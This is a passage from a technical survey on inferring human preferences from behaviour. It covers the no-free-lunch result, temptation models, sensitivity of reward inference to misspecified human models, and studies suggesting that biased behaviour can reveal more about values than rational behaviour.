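Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call.

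If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. If she wanted money, the code would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. If she wanted Bob, the code would estimate that chance from his behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the observer would have to know that a variable called "P_win" stands for the chance of winning, and the variables in a brain have no labels. An observer could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already make many assumptions when they interpret such behaviour.

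People nevertheless routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the no-free-lunch result applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation, which they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The experiments with onlookers in earlier sections seem better used as direct evidence about these shared assumptions.

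A machine could adopt those assumptions by learning from what people say about their own values and lapses, as *Reward learning summary* recommends. The same post warns that people's values would still be underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation, and says that settling them is more like defining values than discovering them. Some evidence for this comes from psychologists, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Manipulation is a harder case because two explanations fit the same behaviour. People who buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may now want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want.

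### Choices made before temptation

Milli's work on temptation, mentioned earlier, shows how much depends on which behaviour the observer sees. She uses a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which each item has a commitment value c, its worth to the person without temptation, and a temptation value t. The person picks the item with the highest c + t from a menu, while the menu as a whole is worth

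U(menu) = max(c + t) − max t

The subtraction means that a tempting item can make a menu worse even if the person resists it. Suppose two dieters have these values:

| | Dieter who wants salad | Dieter who wants cake |
|---|---|---|
| Salad (c, t, total) | 3, 0, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cake (c, t, total) | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Choice when both are on the menu | Cake | Cake |
| Worth of a restaurant with only salad | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
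| Worth of a restaurant with both | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Milli proves that any record of choices from menus also fits a person who ranks the items in the opposite order before temptation. Both dieters eat the cake, for example, but they choose different restaurants, so a question about restaurants tells them apart. The method needs fewer questions than the number of possible menus suggests, because a menu's worth depends only on the item the person would pick and the most tempting one. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus but at most 55 different levels of worth.

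Choosing a restaurant is behaviour too, so behaviour can reveal what someone wants even when temptation hides it. But the method works only if people choose restaurants wisely and if the choice they make at home is the one that should define their values. Someone who planned at home to get the opposite of what they wanted would choose the same restaurants with the opposite values. Milli's result is therefore best read as evidence that a single well-placed normative assumption can make it possible to infer a great deal about values from behaviour.

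### What stays hidden when the model of the bias is correct

The arguments so far concern observers who don't know the planner. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate ask what an observer who does know it still can't learn. This observer knows exactly how the person discounts, how noisy their choices are and whether they are naive or sophisticated, and has unlimited data about one environment.

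In Skalse and Abate's example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps, the person can go home instead, which is worth 0. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person buys the membership but never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate also describe a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

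Now take another naive person, who enjoys buying memberships (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0).

| Rewards (buy, exercise, benefits) | Advantage of buying over going home | Advantage of exercising over going home | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −16, 30 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise (13) |
| 1, −1, 0 | 1 | −1 | Buy and go home (1) |

The two people behave identically, even in how often they slip at random, because a Boltzmann chooser responds only to these advantages. A machine that ignored discounting, as Evans and colleagues do when they define preferences, should help one of them to exercise and leave the other alone. But it can't tell them apart, because the choice at the gym reveals only the cost of exercise plus half of its benefit, and the machine needs the cost plus the whole benefit.

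Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment where the task must eventually end. If the machine discounts the next step differently from the person, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The result covers all three types of agent and any form of discounting.

This ambiguity is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A second gym, whose benefits came one step later, would reveal the cost plus a third of the benefit, and the two observations would determine both numbers. More varied data can therefore help an observer who has the right mistake model, at least in this example, but it can't supply the model.

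### A few assumptions or the whole problem

Both sides accept that an observer has to assume something, but they disagree about how much. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as "no reason for despair". They hope that minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. Economists have had some success this way. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the other group would respond to a change. But those models assume rational agents, and their survey finds relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who aren't rational.

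Christiano thinks that specifying the assumptions is most of the task, because a model of people's mistakes may be as hard to write as a complete model of their behaviour. Whether he is right depends largely on how many cases each assumption covers. The single assumption that people's choices before they are tempted show what they value covers diets, cigarettes and gyms. It doesn't help with someone who overpays for chocolate because of the digits in their social security number, or with two people who disagree about whether a gamble was foolish. If every case of this kind needs its own assumption, the list of normative assumptions will contain most of what the machine was supposed to learn.

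## How much damage a wrong model of the human does

No list of assumptions about human error will ever be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether an approximately right one is good enough. If a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake about what people value, researchers can improve their models gradually and expect better inferences as they go. But if a small mistake can reverse the answer, they can't rely on a better model's inferences unless the model is perfect. Steinhardt and Evans raised the problem in 2017 with a series of examples. Theorists at Berkeley and Oxford have since studied it mathematically and reached quite different conclusions.

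### Actions, information and long-term plans

The general problem is misspecification, in which the process that produced the data is not among the models the observer considers. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who gets every psychological bias right can still make this mistake by misjudging what a person can do, what they know or what they are working towards.

If the observer wrongly thinks an action was available, the person will seem to have avoided it on purpose. Someone who climbs the stairs because the lift is broken will appear to like exercise. The observer also has to decide what counts as an action. Suppose a video shows an attacker striking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the pilot's blow as a choice assumes something about the pilot's mental processes. IRL can't correct that assumption, because its data don't include those processes.

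Mistakes about what a person knows or remembers cause similar errors. If someone keeps resetting passwords because they forget them, an observer who assumes perfect memory may infer that resetting passwords is the goal. Long-term plans are hard to infer because most records of behaviour are short or incomplete. A website may record that a student reads course notes every day, but not the exam or job that the reading was for.

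The most detailed example concerns procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the ninth day to do it. A perfect planner would never do this, because a task worth doing at all is best done on the first day.

A naive hyperbolic discounter might well do it. Take k = 1 and R = 2.5, let the reward arrive the day after the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She therefore puts the work off every day until the ninth, when the only alternative is getting nothing.

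Steinhardt and Evans compared what two observers would infer about R. The first assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After Alice has waited six days, this observer is very confident that R is below 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the trouble to her. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day, because the observer can explain the whole record only by assuming a lot of noise, and very noisy choices give little information about R. The second observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting at an unknown rate, and never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper.

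The damage from the first observer's mistake depends on when the machine acts. A machine that acted on day seven might cancel the paper, while one that waited until the end would have learned almost nothing from nine days of watching. The second observer avoids the false conclusion but does not necessarily find the right value of R.

Testing a model's predictions may not expose such a mistake. Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys dull work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it gets two days wrong for some other reason, it scores 98%, below the model with the wrong values. Shah and colleagues' experiment later showed the same problem in practice, when the best predictor of behaviour obtained almost no reward.

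Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect the right model to predict details too, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, but they offer a cautionary example from linguistics. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet programs that treated text as a plain string of words predicted the next word better than programs that used trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100. An observer would need some idea of the person's goals to identify those predictions.

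### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relation between error in the human model and error in the inferred reward. They describe the reward by a set of numbers θ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They measure the model error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal everywhere.

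A very small error in the model of the human can provably produce a huge error in the inferred reward. For example, say a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward depends on a parameter θ. Low numbers are better when θ is close to 0, and high numbers are better when it is close to 1. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that when θ is almost 0, the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, so that each point in it is a billion times as likely as the Boltzmann rule implies. The most likely single choice for someone with θ near 0 is then 1, and when they pick it, the observer's estimate of θ is as wrong as possible.

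The quirk hardly changes the person's behaviour overall. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person's choice falls inside it less than once in a thousand times, and the divergence is only about 0.01. The proof extends this to any set of observations in any task with continuous actions, by placing a quirk at exactly the actions the observer happened to see. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The example supports them, because this person would almost never make the choice that misled the observer, and seeing a few more choices would probably have corrected the observer's mistake.

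Their second result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The limit requires "strong log-concavity", which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. However, Hong and colleagues found a simple case where the condition fails. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. It is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

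They impose the condition on both the person and the model. With unlimited data, however, only the model needs to meet it, which is useful because researchers can check their own model but not the person. The true θ fits the behaviour worse than the inferred θ by at most the divergence, and the curvature makes this gap at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two values of θ.

The value of c matters as much as the divergence. A small c means behaviour depends only weakly on what the person values. With a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most 0.1 if c is 2, and at most 1 if c is 0.02.

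For two biases, Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias. If the person discounts at γ* and the model assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

The guarantee is weak when people look far ahead. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the formula allows a divergence of up to 400. A person who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.4 from a model that assigns the four actions equal probability.

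Their experiments gave more encouraging results than this formula. In three gridworlds, simulated people could head for a goal worth θ or settle for a nearer stop worth 1. Some of them underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer ignored both biases, and the error in its estimate of θ grew gradually with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer where the pad was.

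In the test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-optimal play therefore inferred the wrong location for the landing pad. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the observer's model of the players, the error fell steadily.

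This is evidence that ordinary human mistakes need not behave like the contrived quirk. But the observer had to infer only one number, and the models improved by having the right answer mixed into them. Researchers who correct one bias at a time can't be sure of moving straight towards the truth. In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, some wrong models left the observer worse off than if it had relied on its prior alone.

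### What the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which mistakes in the model of the human are harmless however much data the observer has. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while their looser standard requires only that the two have the same best policies. They applied both standards to the perfect planner, the Boltzmann rule and a general form of the maximum-entropy model, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

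| The observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann rule can meet the looser standard even when it is quite inaccurate. For example, it still does so if the person takes the best action 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, although the rule describes a different pattern of mistakes. But the guarantee fails for the smoker who wants to quit, because he most often chooses to smoke.

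The maximum-entropy model lacks this simple guarantee because it doesn't always make the best action the most common. In the earlier example of three routes to a station, the model's traveller turns right two times in three because two of the routes lie that way. The traveller would still usually turn right if the left route were slightly better.

These results treat an inferred reward function as either right or wrong, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) added a measure of how wrong it is. The squared distance that Hong and colleagues used can mislead. Doubling all the rewards produces a large distance without changing any decision, and changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 produces a very small distance but can reverse a decision.

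Their measure, called STARC, first removes everything that has no effect on how a reward function ranks policies, then rescales what is left to a length of 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. For a single choice that a person makes repeatedly, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. Suppose a cafe, a noodle shop and a donut shop are really worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone:

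| Inferred worth (cafe, noodles, donuts) | STARC distance from the truth | What a machine would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 | Cafe |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | Cafe |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | Noodles |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | Anything |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | Donuts |

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated reward functions, but by their own formula such functions are about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, and in the third row the person loses half of what is at stake. The measure is useful because it gives an upper bound on the damage from optimisation. If a machine switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks at least as high, the person's loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies,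 is at most a constant times the distance.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an observer who is wrong about how a person discounts the future can infer a reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one. This holds for all three standard models, however small the difference between the true and assumed discount factors. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that a slight error about discounting would cause only a slight error in the inferred reward function.

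A small example shows how this can happen. A person can carry out a plan with one reward now and another at the next step, or do nothing, which is worth 0. The person discounts by 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. From how often the person carries out the plan, the observer works out that it is worth 1 to them. Many pairs of rewards would explain this:

| Inferred rewards (now, next step) | Worth of the plan at 0.91 | Worth of the plan at 0.90 |
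|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −8.1, 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −90, 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −181, 200 | 1 | −1 |

All four pairs fit the behaviour equally well. A machine that plans at 0.91 in the same situation will recommend the plan whichever pair it has inferred. But a machine that planned at the person's own rate of 0.90 would reject the plan if it had inferred the last pair. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor has reversed its advice. A smaller error would reverse it only if the rewards were larger.

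A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose someone walks on ice, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on ice. On dry ground, where the person always goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed transition probabilities, even for one action in one state, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

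They also show that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards is safe against small errors in the behaviour. If a cafe is worth 100.01 and a donut shop 100, the Boltzmann rule with α = 1 predicts 50.25% of visits to the cafe. A quirk that lowered this to 49.75% would reverse the inferred ranking. This seems harmless if the person hardly cares which they get. But behaviour depends only on the product of α and the rewards, so someone who cares a lot and chooses almost at random would behave the same way, and for that person the mistake would be serious.

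A more refined choice rule would not remove these problems. In a longer paper combining their results, Skalse and Abate show that the looser standard also fails for any model that derives behaviour from the optimal Q-values, if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse restated the results in a 2025 Oxford thesis. The 2024 paper had left open whether hyperbolic discounters cause the same problems as ordinary ones. Skalse and Abate's later result, described in the previous section, is a discouraging partial answer, because it shows that even a correct model of hyperbolic discounters is generally not enough.

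### Worst cases and hard optimisation

The Berkeley and Oxford proofs are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one value of θ fits the behaviour best. In the table of plans, a line of reward pairs fits equally well, so the curvature c along that line is zero and the limit of 2/c times the divergence becomes infinite. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that it is present in most real cases. The table supports their objection, because a slightly wrong discount rate is dangerous there precisely when the behaviour leaves the rewards ambiguous.

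The table also shows why experimental results can look much better than the worst case. The last two pairs require an enormous sacrifice now and an enormous benefit later that almost cancel out. An observer whose prior favours modest rewards would pick one of the first two pairs and be wrong by at most 0.1. This prior seems reasonable for small everyday choices, but it is less safe for decisions such as training for a career or saving for old age, where large sacrifices now do bring large benefits later.

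A system that optimises hard can choose a disastrous plan even if its inferred reward function is right about most plans. Suppose the function is accurate for 999 plans out of 1,000 but rates the remaining plan, a disastrous one, as the best. A machine that chose at random would pick that plan once in a thousand times, while one that searched all the plans for the best would pick it every time. The limit from Hong and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it applies to the distance between the inferred and true reward values, not to the results of acting on the inferred ones. They say that some environments will amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so no limit on performance is possible without knowing where the machine will operate.

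The Oxford approach is better suited to such a system. STARC takes the worst case over plans, which is appropriate because the machine searches for plans that score highly. But the proofs also take the worst case over what the person values, which is probably too pessimistic because nothing searches for the human values that would mislead the observer most. Designers need a guarantee that covers every plan the machine might choose but only the values people are likely to have.

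Skalse and Abate sketch a way to show that a model of the human is probably safe to use. Researchers would name a set of reward functions that contained the true one with 95% probability. The set could consist of simple reward functions, for example. If the learning program always chose from that set when something in it fitted the behaviour, researchers would need to prove the model safe only for that set. But to choose the set, they would already have to know a good deal about what people value.

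## Whether irrational behaviour reveals more or less than rational behaviour

In simulations for *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an observer could often infer more about what a person wanted from biased behaviour than from perfect planning, if the observer knew exactly how the person was biased. An observer who wrongly attributed the bias to random noise sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour altogether.

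Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour because the best action is often the same under many different reward functions. A perfect planner takes that action under all of them, so an observer can't tell which one the planner has, whereas a biased person may act differently under each.

### Changing one part of the Bellman update at a time

To compare many biases on equal terms, Chan and colleagues started from value iteration and its Bellman update:

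V(s) = max Σ T(s,a,s′) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Each biased planner changes one part of this update.

| Part changed | Bias | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | An average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value) |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | T(s,a,s′)ⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | T(s,a,s′) × exp(ω[R + γV(s′)]), rescaled to add up to 1 |
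| Reward | Prospect bias | log(1 + G) for a gain of G, and −c log(1 + L) for a loss of L |
| Sum | Caring only about the peak | The larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV(s′) |
| Discount | Myopia | A smaller γ, or only h rounds of the update |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | [R + V(s′)]/[1 + kV(s′)] in place of R + γV(s′) |

Each bias has a number that sets its strength, which for optimism is ω. Suppose a step has two equally likely outcomes, one worth a point more than the other. An optimist with ω = 1 puts the chance of the better outcome at 73%, and one with ω = 3.16 puts it at 96%. A negative ω produces a pessimist.

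The scheme gives quite different biases a common form, but it simplifies some of them and cannot represent false beliefs about the current state. Under its hyperbolic formula, a reward of X that is d steps away is worth X/(1 + dkX), but the order of two rewards never changes as they come nearer. The model therefore leaves out the preference reversals that led the walker in the earlier example to the donut shop.

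### The frozen lake

Chan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a frozen lake, a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two prizes. A walker moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. The walker loses 10 points for falling into the hole, and each prize is worth between 0 and 4.

Suppose the walker is beside the hole, and the observer knows that one prize is worth 4 and the other 1, but not which is which. Going up leads towards one prize and going down towards the other, but either step risks a slip into the hole. A perfect planner therefore steps away from the hole whichever prize is larger, and an observer who sees this step learns nothing about the prizes. An optimist with ω = 3.16 multiplies the odds of an outcome that is 10 points worse by e^(−31.6), so it in effect ignores the hole and steps towards the larger prize.

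The standard measure of what the observer learns is the mutual information between the rewards θ and the policy π:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π)

H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty before seeing any behaviour, and H(θ|π) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the policy. With two equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty starts at one bit. The optimist's step removes it and so conveys one bit, while the perfect planner's step leaves it unchanged and conveys nothing. The difference may shrink over a longer walk, because a perfect planner may turn towards the larger prize once clear of the hole.

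Other biases let an observer distinguish other reward functions. Suppose the far prize is worth 4 and the near prize is worth either 1 or nothing. A perfect planner goes round the hole to the far prize in both cases. A myopic walker who looks five steps ahead goes for the near prize only if it is worth 1, so an observer can tell from the walker's path which value it has.

### What random mistakes reveal

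Chan and colleagues proved that in some environments a perfect planner reveals nothing about the rewards, while some irrational planner reveals them completely. They acknowledge that the irrational planner in their proof is contrived. It encodes each reward function as a distinct pattern of behaviour.

The second proof is more useful because it concerns the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between going to a cafe and staying at home. Staying at home is worth 0, and the observer knows that the cafe is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, but not which of these.

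| Worth of the cafe | Visits by a perfect planner | Visits by a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.2% |

The perfect planner behaves the same way in all four cases. The Boltzmann chooser makes fewer mistakes when there is more to lose, so an observer can infer how much the cafe is worth from the rate of mistakes. This works for any number of possible values, so the Boltzmann chooser's behaviour can be more informative than the perfect planner's by any number of bits.

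The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, but a real observer has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. For example, twenty cafe visits in a row are less than twice as probable if the cafe is worth 4 as if it is worth 3. The observer also has to know β, since it can't be separated from the scale of the rewards using behaviour alone.

Chan and colleagues argue that the size of a preference matters when circumstances change. A machine that only had to choose between the cafe and home wouldn't need this extra information, since the perfect planner's choices already show which is better. But suppose the machine can take a gamble that gets the person to the cafe with probability 2/7 and otherwise leaves them worse off by 1. The gamble is worth taking if the cafe is worth 3 (6/7 − 5/7 = 1/7) but not if it is worth 2 (4/7 − 5/7 = −1/7), and a perfect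 planner's visits to the cafe don't show which value is right.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, used the same idea to decide whom to ask. Their program learned how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food matter in a restaurant by asking simulated teachers to compare pairs of restaurants. Before each of 100 questions, it calculated which of 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, would give the most useful answer. On average it began with the more rational teachers, who showed which features were good or bad, and then moved to less rational ones, whose mistakes showed how much each feature mattered. This gave more accurate results than always asking the most rational teacher. The program was given every teacher's β in advance, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

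The time people take to decide can provide similar information without requiring them to make mistakes. *ResponseRank* (2025) relies on a standard model in which people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applied the idea to an experiment in which people chose between rewards available at different times, and found that response times helped predict their choices. Response times can be hard to interpret, because on difficult tasks people's errors are often faster than their correct answers.

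### How often bias helped in simulations

Chan and colleagues tested whether such cases are common using 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the person's bias and its exact strength watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule. The observer's score was the log loss, −log P(true reward function), so lower is better. An observer who learned nothing would score log 64, or 4.16.

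Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a perfect planner. The advantage was largest at 30 steps, where optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best result, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Despite its name, the illusion of control with n = 0.1 describes people who underestimate their control, treating a 90% chance of going the right way as about 55%.

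These results are weaker evidence for the value of systematic bias than they may seem. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias before comparing it with perfect planning, and many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The results therefore show that most biases would help at some strength, but not that they would help at the strength found in real people. Perfect planning is also easy to beat. Ordinary random noise beat it, and only two of the systematic biases did better than noise at its best setting.

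The frozen lake gave similar results to the random MDPs. Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver trying to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed, so its uncertainty began at log 4, or 1.386. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
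| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. The figures suggest that the observer was learning little more than whether the driver had left the road. If one of four equally likely weights makes the driver overtake, the observer gains 0.562 on this scale by seeing whether it happens, or 0.693 if two of them do.

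A second method, which returns a single best estimate of the reward, also did better with short-sighted drivers. Its estimates were nearly parallel to the true weights at horizon 3 (a cosine similarity of 0.999) but far from parallel at horizon 7 (0.350). However, Chan and colleagues started the method's search at the true weights, an advantage no real observer would have.

In the driving example, the driver who stays on the road reveals less, but would be the better teacher for a machine that only had to copy the driver. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task to a robot, for example by planning only a short way ahead. This resembles the teaching demonstrations described earlier, in which people doubled back over safe tiles to show a learner that they were safe. Those people had to think about what the learner would conclude, while a short-sighted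 demonstrator only has to plan less.

### When the observer doesn't know about the bias

All these gains depend on a correct model of the person. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. The loss was much greater than any difference between biases, and sometimes greater than the loss from making no inference. This can happen because a flat prior over 64 reward functions gives the true one a probability of 1/64, while a misled observer may become nearly certain of a wrong one. If the probability of the true function falls to 1/1,000, the log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91.

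On the frozen lake, a walker who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the lower prize because the upper one is out of view. A Boltzmann walker would do this only if the lower prize were worth nearly as much as the upper one, so an observer who assumes a Boltzmann walker concludes that it is. More walks of the same kind would make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

An approximate model of the bias avoids much of this damage. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who mistook one form of myopia for the other, such as a short horizon for a low γ. But learning more from a biased person than from a perfect planner is a much higher standard, and Chan and colleagues say it still requires a precise model of the bias.

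*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found the same pattern in people who are still learning a task. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who understands the buttons has no reason to prefer either, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. In a gridworld with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than experienced people when both were fairly noisy (β = 2), but less informative when both were reliable (β = 10). After 181 walks, an observer who wrongly assumed that a learner's policy was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%. An observer who knew that the person was learning, but was somewhat wrong about how, usually did much better.

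### Real people and unknown biases

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because experimenters can't assign biases to volunteers and don't know what volunteers really want. Each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several. Later studies have tested parts of the argument on people, but none has shown that a real person's bias reveals more about their values than rational behaviour would.

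*Human irrationality* argues that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them act rationally. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can be made to fit the observer's model instead. They taught volunteers the rewards in a delivery game, then trained some to judge short routes only by the points collected and others by how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. When ten people in each group compared pairs of routes in the same game, both kinds of training brought their answers closer to the intended model. In a new game, only training in the first rule did. The researchers suspect that the second rule, which is harder to apply, had tired people out.

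Judging a route only by its points is a form of myopia, because it ignores where the route ends. The study is therefore the closest thing to a test of Chan and colleagues' idea about training people to be short-sighted, and its results are mixed. When the screen showed each route's point total, a program that accounted for this myopia learned good rewards more often than it did from people who saw no totals. But the program did comparatively badly when people had only been trained to count points.

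Horter and colleagues take the opposite approach to bias and try to reduce its influence on the inference. A language model estimates the probability D that a person's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the program then sets β for that answer alone:

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. In the main test, three-quarters of the training answers were biased. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. This fell to about 1.7% after training with a fixed β but rose to 67.6% with a variable β. Lowering β equally for all answers doesn't help, because the biased answers still outnumber the unbiased ones. The method requires only a guess about which answers are biased, not a model of how the bias works, but it discards any information the biased answers might contain. It also depends on the language model's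 ability to recognise each bias. For the four kinds of bias that the model identified little better than chance, the gain was at most one percentage point. The biased answers were simulated in this study too.

The best evidence from people supports the more modest claim that their errors are not just noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a model that allows for systematic mistakes and predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann rule. The paper left inferring rewards to later work. Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered the attention biases of simulated drivers, and they name tests on human behaviour as an important next step.

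Before an observer can benefit from a person's bias, it has to identify that bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that watching the person's choices is sometimes not enough. Suppose someone keeps choosing between restaurants and learns from each meal. One restaurant is good half the time, but this person remembers 40% of its bad meals as good. They will come to think it is good 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, and their choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose restaurant really is good 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which person it is watching. Chan and colleagues' observer doesn't face this problem, because it knows the environment, which here would include how good the restaurant is.

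Confirmation bias is easier to detect, at least for an observer who can intervene. People with this bias discount bad results more heavily the more confident they are. Biechy and colleagues have the observer wait until the person is confident in one option and then make that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. If the run of failures is long enough, the observer can tell the two apart with as little error as they want. Whether an observer could detect the bias without intervening is an open question.

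## The computing cost of simulating a planner for every hypothesis

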